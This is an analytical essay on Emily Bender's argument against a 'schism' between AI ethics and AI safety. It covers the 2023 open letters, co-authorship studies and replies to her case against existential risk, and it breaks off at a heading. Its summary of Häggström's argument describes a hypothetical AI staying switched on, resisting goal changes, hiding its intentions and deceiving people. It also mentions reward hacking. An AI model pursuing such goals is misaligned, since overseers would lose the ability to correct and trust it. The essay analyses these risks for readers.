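# Emily Bender's 2023 essay against the idea of a "schism" between AI ethics and AI safety

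## The essay, the two camps and the open letters of 2023

In July 2023 the linguist Emily M. Bender published an essay on Medium titled "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". She argues that AI ethics and AI safety were never one field, whereas the word "schism" implies that a single community of people worried about AI split in two. She also attacks the claim, important to many people in AI safety, that AI could cause human extinction.

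This account of the essay draws on published descriptions of it and on Bender's other writing, not on its full text. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, a paper about how the two camps see each other, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023, updated September 2024) quote one remark from the essay, that elites worry about extinction because AI would probably not hurt them before it had hurt "everyone else on the planet". They also cite the essay for harsher charges, including that the concerns of AI safety are all rooted in eugenics and contain nothing of value. They paraphrase each of these charges in a few words, in a paper written to reconcile the camps, and Bender's own wording may be more qualified.

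### Bender and "Stochastic Parrots"

Bender came to the debate from linguistics. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she earned a doctorate in the subject at Stanford in 2000, has taught at the University of Washington since 2003 and directs its computational linguistics laboratory. Much of her earlier work was on grammars precise enough for a computer to process, including grammars of endangered languages. In 2018 she also began writing about the data behind language technology, when she and Batya Friedman proposed "data statements" to help mitigate bias in these systems.

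Bender's best-known work on AI is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, March 2021), a paper about the race to build ever larger language models, the kind of system that later powered ChatGPT. She and her colleagues used "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that picks each next word from patterns in an enormous amount of text, without understanding what the words mean. Among other things, they recommended asking whether a planned system "supports stakeholder values" and looking for research directions other than making the models bigger.

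The paper became famous partly because of events at Google, where several of its contributors worked. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, left in late 2020 after a disagreement over the paper. Google's Jeff Dean said that she had resigned, but Brookings noted that Gebru and others dispute this, and press reports usually say she was fired. According to VentureBeat, Google told other members of the team to take their names off the manuscript. The published version therefore lists four authors, one of them under the transparent pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell", while Bender (2022) names six collaborators in slides for *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. This is why the group later signed a statement as the paper's "listed authors".

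According to Bristow and colleagues, a common complaint in AI ethics is that companies have punished people for raising present harms and now spend heavily on the concerns of AI safety, or at least claim to take them seriously.

### Two camps and their vocabulary

AI ethics here means research and advocacy on harms from AI systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. The subtitle of "Stochastic Parrots", "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", is a fair example of the field's questions.

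AI safety means research on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it, though some authors define it more broadly. Joseph Carlsmith posed a typical question in the title of a 2022 paper, "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" The worry is that a capable system might seek power over people because it would help the system reach its goal, and that the system might then be hard to stop. Work on getting AI systems to do what people actually want is called alignment, and many writers use "alignment" and "safety" interchangeably.

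An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, quoted in Skeptic, includes anything that would permanently and drastically destroy the potential of intelligent life from Earth, even if some of that life survived. Bristow and colleagues found that people in AI ethics also call a risk existential when it threatens the existence of a particular person or community, so two people can agree that AI poses existential risks but mean quite different things.

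Critics of AI safety constantly refer to two further terms, longtermism and effective altruism. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. It holds that people in the far future matter morally as much as people alive today. Since there may be vastly more of them, on this view an extinction that prevented all their lives would be far worse than almost anything else. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and many AI safety researchers come from it. Someone who accepts neither can still fear an AI catastrophe if they expect it soon enough to kill people alive today.

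The names of the camps are themselves a problem. Longtermism is a position in moral philosophy, so it is odd to reserve the word "ethics" for its opponents. Bristow and colleagues point out that reserving "safety" for extinction risk suggests that a biased policing tool is not a safety problem for the people it misidentifies. The meaning of "AI safety" had also changed within a few years. The term once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to an April 2023 Washington Post guide republished by ITPro Today as *Doomsday to Utopia*.

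Bristow and colleagues attribute much of the division between the camps to different estimates of how likely AI is to escape human control. People in AI safety generally think that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while people in AI ethics tend to think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. This difference leads to disagreements about urgency and money. It also causes a good deal of the mutual suspicion, because people who think a warning is baseless tend to question the motives of whoever gives it. The camps' values differ too. AI safety leans towards the greatest good of the greatest number, including future people, and AI ethics towards those who now carry the heaviest burdens. Still, both groups distrust the technology companies' handling of these matters and want regulation.

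### Before the letters

The idea of two hostile camps predates the public quarrel of 2023. On 10 August 2022 the journalist Kelsey Piper published a Vox article headlined "There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers. Here's why they're deeply divided." Piper described teams working on moral concerns about AI systems, and fewer teams working on the risk that human oversight will fail as the systems grow more powerful. In passages that the Genetic Literacy Project (2022) reprinted that September, Piper called them "two camps that sometimes stridently dislike each other". Piper wrote that people in ethics saw the alignment researchers as neglecting real problems out of an obsession with future ones that might never arrive. Bristow and colleagues date the article to August 2023 in their reference list, which would make it look like a product of the open letters, but it came out more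 than seven months before the first of them.

Others had noticed the same hostility. In November 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a talk on AI safety in Texas. He had recently begun a year's leave to work on the subject at OpenAI. Aaronson said that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), who retells the story, finds the remark exaggerated but truer than one might wish. Aaronson's mistake shows that even an accomplished scientist in a neighbouring field could take the two for one.

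### The pause letter and the reply

The quarrel reached a wide public in the last week of March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the Institute was not asking for a halt to AI research in general or the withdrawal of products already on the market. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter. Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the Institute, was among the first.

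The pause letter mixed the concerns of both camps. Its signers asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and automate away all the jobs. They also asked whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of our civilization. They wanted new regulators, watermarks to tell real media from synthetic, audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for technical safety research.

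The letter opens with the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity", and a footnote cites twelve works in support. "Stochastic Parrots" comes first because the list is alphabetical, and Carlsmith's paper on power-seeking AI is three places below it. Margaret Mitchell, listed as "Shmitchell" on "Stochastic Parrots", had told VentureBeat that the team wrote the paper in a hurry because, without it, researchers would have no work on the harms of language models to cite. The letter did cite it, but Mitchell and the other listed authors thought the letter was wrong-headed.

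Bender objected at once, saying on Twitter that the letter seemed to feed the hype about AI even as it claimed to point out the dangers (Fortune, 2023). Bender was glad to see the question about propaganda but called the ones after it "unhinged", a word that appeared in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

On 31 March the four listed authors replied together on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with a number of the letter's recommendations, including "provenance and watermarking systems", and noted that they had proposed these themselves in 2021. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI, and added that academics financially tied to Silicon Valley should not make them either.

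But they wrote that all this was "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". Bender uses "AI hype" to mean exaggerated claims about what AI systems are or can do, whether in advertisements or in warnings that AI could destroy humanity. The group argued that the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to imagine a sentient being behind systems like ChatGPT and so trust their output uncritically. They also objected that it attributes agency to the machine, when accountability belongs with the people who built it. They traced the letter's priorities to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI is doing today.

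They named three such harms that they thought the letter left out: the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data; the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and pollutes the supply of information; and the concentration of power in a few hands. The charge fits the first better than the other two. The letter does not mention the workers who filter the systems' output or the artists whose work companies take for training, but it does mention propaganda and object to leaving decisions to a few technology executives. It does not describe any of these harms as something particular companies were already doing.

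The remedies reflect that difference. Gebru and colleagues wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold them responsible for what their products produce. They also wanted gig workers, artists and migrants who face automated border controls to have a say. They rejected the idea that society must "adapt" to a technology whose course a few privileged people had chosen.

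The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, defended the citation in remarks carried by Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*: "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." This defence does not help much, because the sentence was about "human-competitive intelligence", exactly the words the listed authors had singled out as hype. The Institute had a better answer on present harms. In its published answers to questions about the letter, it acknowledged discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power and damage to labour, and thanked the scholars who had brought them to light.

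The other researchers in the footnote did not fit neatly into two camps. Shiri Dori-Hacohen agreed with some of the letter but disagreed with how it used a paper she had co-written on current AI as a possible contributor to existential risk. She said AI need not reach human-level intelligence to make dangers such as climate change and nuclear war worse. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, was content with the letter and thought it sensible to prepare for unlikely events with dire consequences.

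### The extinction statement and the press

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk* (here the CAIS statement). It is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signers, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning. The Center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such fears and to show them how many others shared their concerns.

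The sentence doesn't commit anyone to an action, which may help explain who signed it. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted at the time of the pause letter that the heads of the companies selling the most advanced systems had not signed it. Now some of them were declaring that their own business might end in human extinction. This did not reassure critics who already suspected that talk of extinction served as advertising. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Hendrycks presented the two kinds of danger together, saying that governments and companies had to deal with misinformation and malicious use, and "also" with the possibility that future systems would threaten human existence.

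Much of the press presented the story as a fight. Nature ran an editorial in June with the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which presented the two concerns as a choice. Reporters did not always describe two sides, however. Semafor had found several groups with competing interests, and the Washington Post warned in its guide to the "rival factions" that their membership was fluid. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), which appeared on Schneier on Security soon after Bender's essay, describes three "deeply divided" factions. The stark division between one camp concerned with the present and another concerned with the future therefore owes more to Piper's article and the exchange over the pause letter than to the coverage as a whole.

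Bristow and colleagues think that both the press and social media overstated the conflict, and the published version of their paper calls AI ethics and AI safety "overlapping communities". Newsrooms have since moved some way towards that view. McQue's (2026) guide for the American broadcaster NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies instead of a clash between two sides. The picture at the top shows Gebru and Hinton next to Steve Bannon.

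## Were AI ethics and AI safety ever one field?

Bender argues that "schism" misdescribes the distance between AI ethics and AI safety, because a schism divides something that was once whole, and the two were never a whole.

The reasoning is valid, and the first premise is true if "schism" strictly means a split in something that was once united. The Catholic and Orthodox churches, for example, were one church until the schism of 1054. Many people use the word loosely for any bad-tempered divide, and they make no claim about the past for Bender to correct. Anyone who says there is a schism in the strict sense is right only if the second premise is false and AI ethics and AI safety were once one field.

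Whether AI ethics and AI safety were ever one field depends on what "one field" means. Two groups of researchers might have grown out of the same worries and the same circle of people, they might share institutions and authors, or they might only work on the same problems. Shared problems are not enough for a schism, which requires that people now in two camps, or their predecessors, once belonged to one. Physicists and chemists both study molecules, for example, but nobody thinks they have had a schism.

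### Origins

The best evidence for separate origins comes from researchers at Princeton who began tracking the rise of AI safety in spring 2022. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023), by one of these researchers, explains that they first identified the research, fellowships and institutions that funders were supporting, and read the founding texts on existential risk. They found a tightly networked set of communities whose ideas came from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and competitions with prize pools of up to $1 million held these communities together. A newcomer might read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argue about it on the Effective Altruism Forum and then find a job in alignment through 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, without encountering research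 on biased hiring software or facial recognition.

The group studied only one of the two camps, and a search that starts from funders tends to find people those funders like. Ahmed also notes that a growing number of people enter AI safety without any attachment to effective altruism or longtermism, and that the field's own catch-all category, "systemic safety", includes privacy and algorithmic bias. Still, the origins of AI ethics seem quite different. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI ethics to critical theory, the social study of science and technology, and applied ethics, and AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

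*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, is rather awkward for Bender's side. It circulated as a draft in 2011, came out in a Cambridge University Press volume in July 2014, and begins with racial discrimination. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses software to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The bank has hidden the applicants' race from the software, yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling, and in a test with ten equally qualified people, the software accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the software is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. With a more transparent method, an auditor might discover that the software uses the addresses of people who come from poor neighbourhoods.

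They then turn to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can work across many domains as people do, and ask how its designers could make it safe without being able to foresee what it will do. Two founders of AI safety thus once treated both algorithmic discrimination, as in the bank's software, and the control of superhuman machines as matters for one "discipline of AI ethics".

This is good evidence that the two fields shared a subject, but weak evidence that they shared a community. Two people from outside discrimination research invented the bank example, and they call the safety of a general system "a qualitatively different class of problem" from the safety of a specialised one.

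The paper that set the early technical agenda of AI safety helps the case for a union even less. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe accidents as one of the ways in which AI might affect society, and define them as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They list five problems:

- avoiding harmful side effects;
- avoiding reward hacking, where a system exploits a loophole in its instructions to score well without doing the job;
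- supervising a system when it is too expensive to check its work often;
- letting it explore without doing damage;
- keeping it reliable in conditions unlike those of its training.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses a household cleaning robot as its running example. As *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) recounts, the robot should not stick its mop into an electrical outlet while it looks for a quicker way to mop. The example concerns neither human extinction nor racial discrimination. It shows that technical safety work in 2016 could address everyday problems, but not that the people doing it belonged to the same field as people studying biased software.

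By then the two sides were already quarrelling. In October 2016 Seth Baum, who works on global catastrophic risk, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that many people in AI had reacted badly to talk of superintelligence. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, who called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Two years later Baum (2018) divided AI experts into "presentist" and "futurist" factions in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. If the two fields were once united and then split, they must therefore have been united before about 2016, when both were still small.

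### Conferences and co-authors

The two main conferences on AI ethics, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both date from 2018. AIES has published work on both ethics and safety.

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) describes a single "AI ethics and society community" with differing priorities. When they presented the paper at AIES, Prunkl worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Whittlestone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. They thought the words "near-term" and "long-term" conflated four questions: how advanced the AI system is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme. Software in use today might, for instance, entrench an injustice for generations, and a debate between two camps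 easily overlooks such long-term effects of current systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research roughly in this area.

A summary of their paper in the June 2020 *State of AI Ethics Report* refers to the "split of the AI Ethics community into near and long term research". An AI ethics publication had therefore used the idea Bender objects to, that one community had divided, three years before her essay.

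Others who wanted the groups to cooperate chose their words more carefully. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers". They thought it was a mistake to see the issues as disconnected, since research directions and policies chosen now could affect what happens much later. ÓhÉigeartaigh was executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the call for cooperation came from the safety side too. Stix and Maas, in *Bridging the gap*, examined what they called an "alleged 'gulf'". They wanted the groups to cooperate through an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal concept in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Their summary for the 2021 *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* calls the groups "sub-communities" of one research space and denies that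 the groups' disagreements fall neatly into two camps.

These writers are evidence that the camps had something in common before 2023. They formed a middle group, several of them in Oxford and Cambridge, and at least one conference published their work. But they proposed connecting the camps rather than restoring an earlier unity, and much of AI safety developed elsewhere. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk built "their own intellectual ecosystem" outside academia.

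Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the groups are now. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics. They kept a paper if it matched at least one keyword and a language model judged it relevant, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

They then scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of keywords. A score of 1 means "pure" safety, 0 means "pure" ethics, and anything in between is mixed. For example, a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword is mixed, with a score of 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, and the rest were split almost equally between pure safety and pure ethics.

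They linked researchers who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They found that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same group, a measure called homophily. They take this to mean that more than four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

It can't mean quite that, because 51% of the people in this network were themselves mixed. Under this scoring rule, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author also can't have written a paper in the collection together, because the paper would need to have only safety keywords and only ethics keywords at once. Yet the published figures include links between the sides, since 73.5% of safety researchers' links stay within safety and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within ethics. For every 100 links between the sides, those percentages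 imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, stay within one side. That total includes no separate mixed group, so the calculation apparently assigned the mixed authors, half of the network, to one side or the other.

So the 83.1% measures how often people who lean the same way write together. The pattern is real, since only roughly half the links would stay on one side if people chose their co-authors without regard to field. But the labelling method creates some of it, because a shared paper's keywords count towards each co-author's label. The keywords are also broad: the safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so a "pure safety" paper may have nothing to do with extinction or loss of control.

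Roytburg and Miller's other headline result is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, though their detailed figures measure people rather than papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, rather than from the divide between safety and ethics.

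Another test measures the share of researcher pairs connected by a chain of up to five co-authorship links. Such chains connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. This supports the claim of a gap between the fields. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, slightly less than between ethics and safety, so by this measure AI ethics is not very cohesive either.

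Roytburg and Miller call this a growing "schism". They have good evidence that the groups tend to keep apart now. But their data begin in 2020, well after Baum described two factions, so they don't show that the groups were ever together. They also give only one homophily figure for the whole period, which doesn't show whether the groups are moving further apart.

### Shared problems

People who never write papers together may still be working on the same problems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), posted in March and since revised, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are everything published at AIES and FAccT since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, to an existing collection of safety papers.

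They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, mark each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how seriously a paper takes up the other field's positions, or the tension between the fields. Integration is how far it brings the concerns of both into one framework. Marks of 1 and 2 count as low, which gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
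| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Excluding 19 papers whose full text was unavailable, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Few were confrontational, but the share was over four times as high among ethics papers (1.48%) as among safety papers (0.34%).

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, which is too strong for what they measured. Someone who publishes a better way to test image classifiers, and has no reason to mention the other field, has not refused anything. The 95.4% figure shows how rarely the quarrel appears in research papers, and it is consistent with many researchers being indifferent to the other field but not hostile to it.

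The counts are also less reliable than they look. To check the model, the researchers classified 272 of the papers themselves: all 172 that it had first put in one of the three rare modes, and 100 that it had called disengaged. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons and changed their own classifications where they found it persuasive. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but made them hardly an independent check. More than 3,000 papers in the disengaged group were left unchecked. If the model misclassified 1% of those, it missed about as many papers as the whole confrontational group contains.

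Choosing papers by venue causes a different problem, because every AIES paper then counts as AI ethics, including Prunkl and Whittlestone's, even though one of them worked at Bostrom's institute. When an AIES paper deals with jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), the study counts it as an ethics paper taking up a safety concern, but it might be a safety researcher's paper at a mixed conference.

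Even so, the two bodies of work overlap. Both include research on opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and malicious use, as well as methods for getting a system to follow human values. Sometimes the same name covers different work. People in AI ethics often want an explanation that somebody can use to challenge a decision, while people in AI safety more often want to look inside a model to predict and control it, and the bank in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example would need both.

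In other cases, each field needs the other to get its own work right. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier research in which methods for reducing a language model's toxic output also biased it against marginalised groups. They found that the fields overlap most directly on values. About 31% of the critical bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones, and some apply a safety technique to the question of whose values a system should follow. Engineering work rarely connects the two fields. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack, compared with one in five disengaged papers.

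The problems the two fields share are a good reason for them to cooperate, and they count against the view that one field has nothing to offer the other. But they don't refute Bender's objection to the word "schism", because two fields can work on the same problems without ever having been one.

### If AI safety means preventing harm

All of these studies sort papers or people by labels that are themselves disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under this definition, which they call the Safety Conception, much of AI ethics has always been AI safety, including research on biased algorithms, breaches of privacy and the use of artists' work without consent.

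They acknowledge that the field hasn't worked this way. In their view, many AI safety researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but in practice treat the field as being about catastrophes from future systems. They find that this narrower usage is as old as the phrase "AI safety" itself, which tends to support Bender's history. Their argument is about which concept would be best. They want one that explains why such different kinds of work belong together, from philosophy about whether machines would seek power to software that detects unusual inputs, and that helps reduce harm. The choice of concept can affect harm because a field's boundaries influence which research gets priority and which experts governments listen to. If a boundary keeps people who study discrimination out of discussions of AI safety policy, more people may suffer discrimination.

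The new boundary would still leave a good part of AI ethics outside AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude questions about power and legitimacy, which they think people don't naturally pose in terms of harm. They also exclude work that values transparency for its own sake, and they see accountability mainly as a matter of justice for people whom AI has already harmed. In the case of the bank, stopping the software from discriminating would count as AI safety, but asking whether the bank had any right to leave the decision to software, or what it owes the people it turned away, would not.

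Bender, Gebru and their listed co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" centred their reply to the pause letter on questions of this sort, asking who should be accountable and who gets to decide. Researchers who share their priorities could accept the Safety Conception and still see a reason to keep a field of their own. They might also worry that, under the name "AI safety", only work that can be described in terms of harm would be funded.

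## Bender's case against existential-risk framing, and the replies

Even if Bender is right that there was never a schism, her case against the idea of existential risk from AI needs separate reasons. Bristow and colleagues cite her essay for four objections to AI safety: that its concerns are untethered from reality, that the work contains nothing of value, that its roots lie in eugenics, and that it appeals to elites because AI is unlikely to harm them before it harms everyone else.

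These are their summaries, and for the first they cite two other texts along with the essay. They present the first two as examples of people in AI ethics using insults instead of arguments, which AI safety researchers complain about. Bender has since explained her reasons more fully in *The AI Con* (2025), a book she wrote with Alex Hanna of DAIR, and in articles, talks and their podcast.

### Is the danger imaginary?

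In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) went through clips from a panel on AI and extinction hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. One panellist, David Krueger, said he would be surprised if superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people, took 20 years to arrive. Bender said she would be surprised too, "'cause I think it's never gonna happen!"

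Bender thinks the people who fear powerful AI and the people who promise it have imagined the same thing. Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, accuse one of the films of confusing products that exist with "the imaginary tech the doomers and boosters believe will come about". Bender also told National Geographic that current tools have little in common with the thinking, feeling AIs of science fiction, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). She doesn't think "AI" names a coherent set of technologies. Bender and Hanna (2025), in *AGI*, also classed AI 2027 as science fiction. In that scenario, published by a group of forecasters, AI matches human abilities across the board by 2027.

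Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the argument that Bender would have to defeat. He is a mathematician who puts himself mostly on the safety side. His argument has three premises:

- It is possible to build a machine vastly better than any human at the kinds of thinking that would help it take over the world.
- People could build one in the not-too-distant future.
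- Unless they take care to align its goals with human values, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

If all three are true, people who keep building more capable AI without solving the alignment problem risk a conflict that humanity could lose.

Häggström bases the first premise on evolution, which produced human intelligence by a crude local search. He thinks it would be bizarre if that search had happened to find the best possible mind, and engineers can also use the brain as a template. He bases the second on how fast estimates have shrunk. In 2020 the most ambitious forecast, by Ajeya Cotra, put the median about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates were below ten years. He thinks the ability to do AI research matters most, because an AI that could do it as well as people might greatly speed up the development of the next one.

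The third premise rests on two ideas about goals. The first is that almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. The second is that some intermediate goals are useful for nearly every final goal. An AI is more likely to get whatever it wants if it stays switched on, acquires resources, keeps people from changing its goals, and hides its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people for paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that an intelligent machine need not share our values. He admits that nobody has proved this premise the way one proves a theorem. The premise is about what may happen and doesn't include a probability.

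Bender rejects the second premise because she thinks what it predicts will never happen. Her reasons also count against the first premise, which Häggström says very nearly follows if we accept that intelligence is a matter of processing information. Bender denies that it is. Bender and Hanna, in *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an excerpt from *The AI Con*, trace the idea to the 1950s, when Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called human beings "instances of certain kinds of very complicated machines". They think this false equivalence between brains and computers has attracted money ever since, first from the Pentagon and now from venture capitalists. Bender's lecture slides, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), put the "computational metaphor" first in her list of ways the AI business dehumanizes people.

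This might be a good reason not to describe people as computers, but it doesn't refute Häggström's first premise, which is about what a machine could accomplish. A machine might accomplish a great deal without resembling a human mind. A chess program, for example, can beat a grandmaster without thinking about chess as a grandmaster does.

Bender's other reason concerns what current systems are. Krueger said the worry was about agents, systems that act on their own, not about chatbots. Bender described agents as "synthetic text extruding machines" that somebody has connected to other programs, which then carry out random actions. She meant to make them sound less impressive, but a text machine with access to a company's email or a power station's controls could do real damage even if it understood nothing. Bender herself said in the same episode that plenty of viruses and bacteria can "take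 us out". Häggström adds that an AI confined to producing text could still act through people, by deceiving or persuading them.

Häggström answers the science-fiction objection by arguing that the 1969 moon landing would have sounded like science fiction in 1920, as smartphones would have in 1980 and GPT-4 in 2017. He concludes that a scenario isn't implausible merely because it contains one or two astonishing technologies. He is right, but plenty of science fiction never came true, so the comparison gives us no reason to believe the scenario. For that we need evidence about what AI can do.

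### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Bender published her essay four months after GPT-4 was released. In *The AI Con*, she and Hanna recall Galactica, a language model that Meta released in November 2022 and promoted as able to "solve math problems", among other things. Meta took down the public demo after three days, by which time scientists had found that it invented citations and produced nonsense in academic prose.

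About four years later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it in terms of chance. The number of primes up to *n* is very close to what we would expect if each whole number *x* above 1 had a 1/ln(*x*) probability of being prime, and the error is never much larger than the square root of *n*.

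The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

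This result answers an objection from the podcast. In May, Hanna had said that high scores on coding tests don't show that a system can do the real-world tasks the tests stand for, and Bender had added that the answers might have been in the training data. Both doubts were reasonable for test scores, but they don't apply to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The training data couldn't have contained a proof because none existed, and mathematicians had wanted one for over 150 years, so finding it was a real task rather than a stand-in for one.

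Bender also complained that people who fear superintelligence keep making predictions that don't come true. Forecasters of a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made the opposite mistake and expected it too late. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the forecast was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 a week before the announcement. He thinks the real expectation was somewhat earlier, because many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, but nowhere near 2026.

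Someone who agrees with Bender could still say that Claude is a text machine hooked up to a proof checker, which threw out whatever didn't work. That doesn't fit Alpöge's account very well. He writes that he brought two ideas together and guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and repeatedly came up with steps that left him in awe. Still, one can define understanding so that Claude has none. Aaronson's title is a joke about this, although many readers took it for an insult to the machine. Häggström's first two premises don't depend on the answer because they are about capability, and proving the Riemann hypothesis demonstrates capability whether or not the machine understands the proof.

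The proof makes Bender's "never" much harder to defend, but it does not establish that a machine could take over the world. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check answers with near certainty, which lets an AI try things and learn quickly from its failures. Winning people's trust or running an organisation for years gives no such clear signal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose remarks Mowshowitz reprints, expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", which he says includes making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade but suggests that the process could go further. How far the comparison holds depends on how much of AI research has answers that a machine can check. Shorter training runs and higher scores are easier to measure than good choices of research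 question.

### What would loss of control require?

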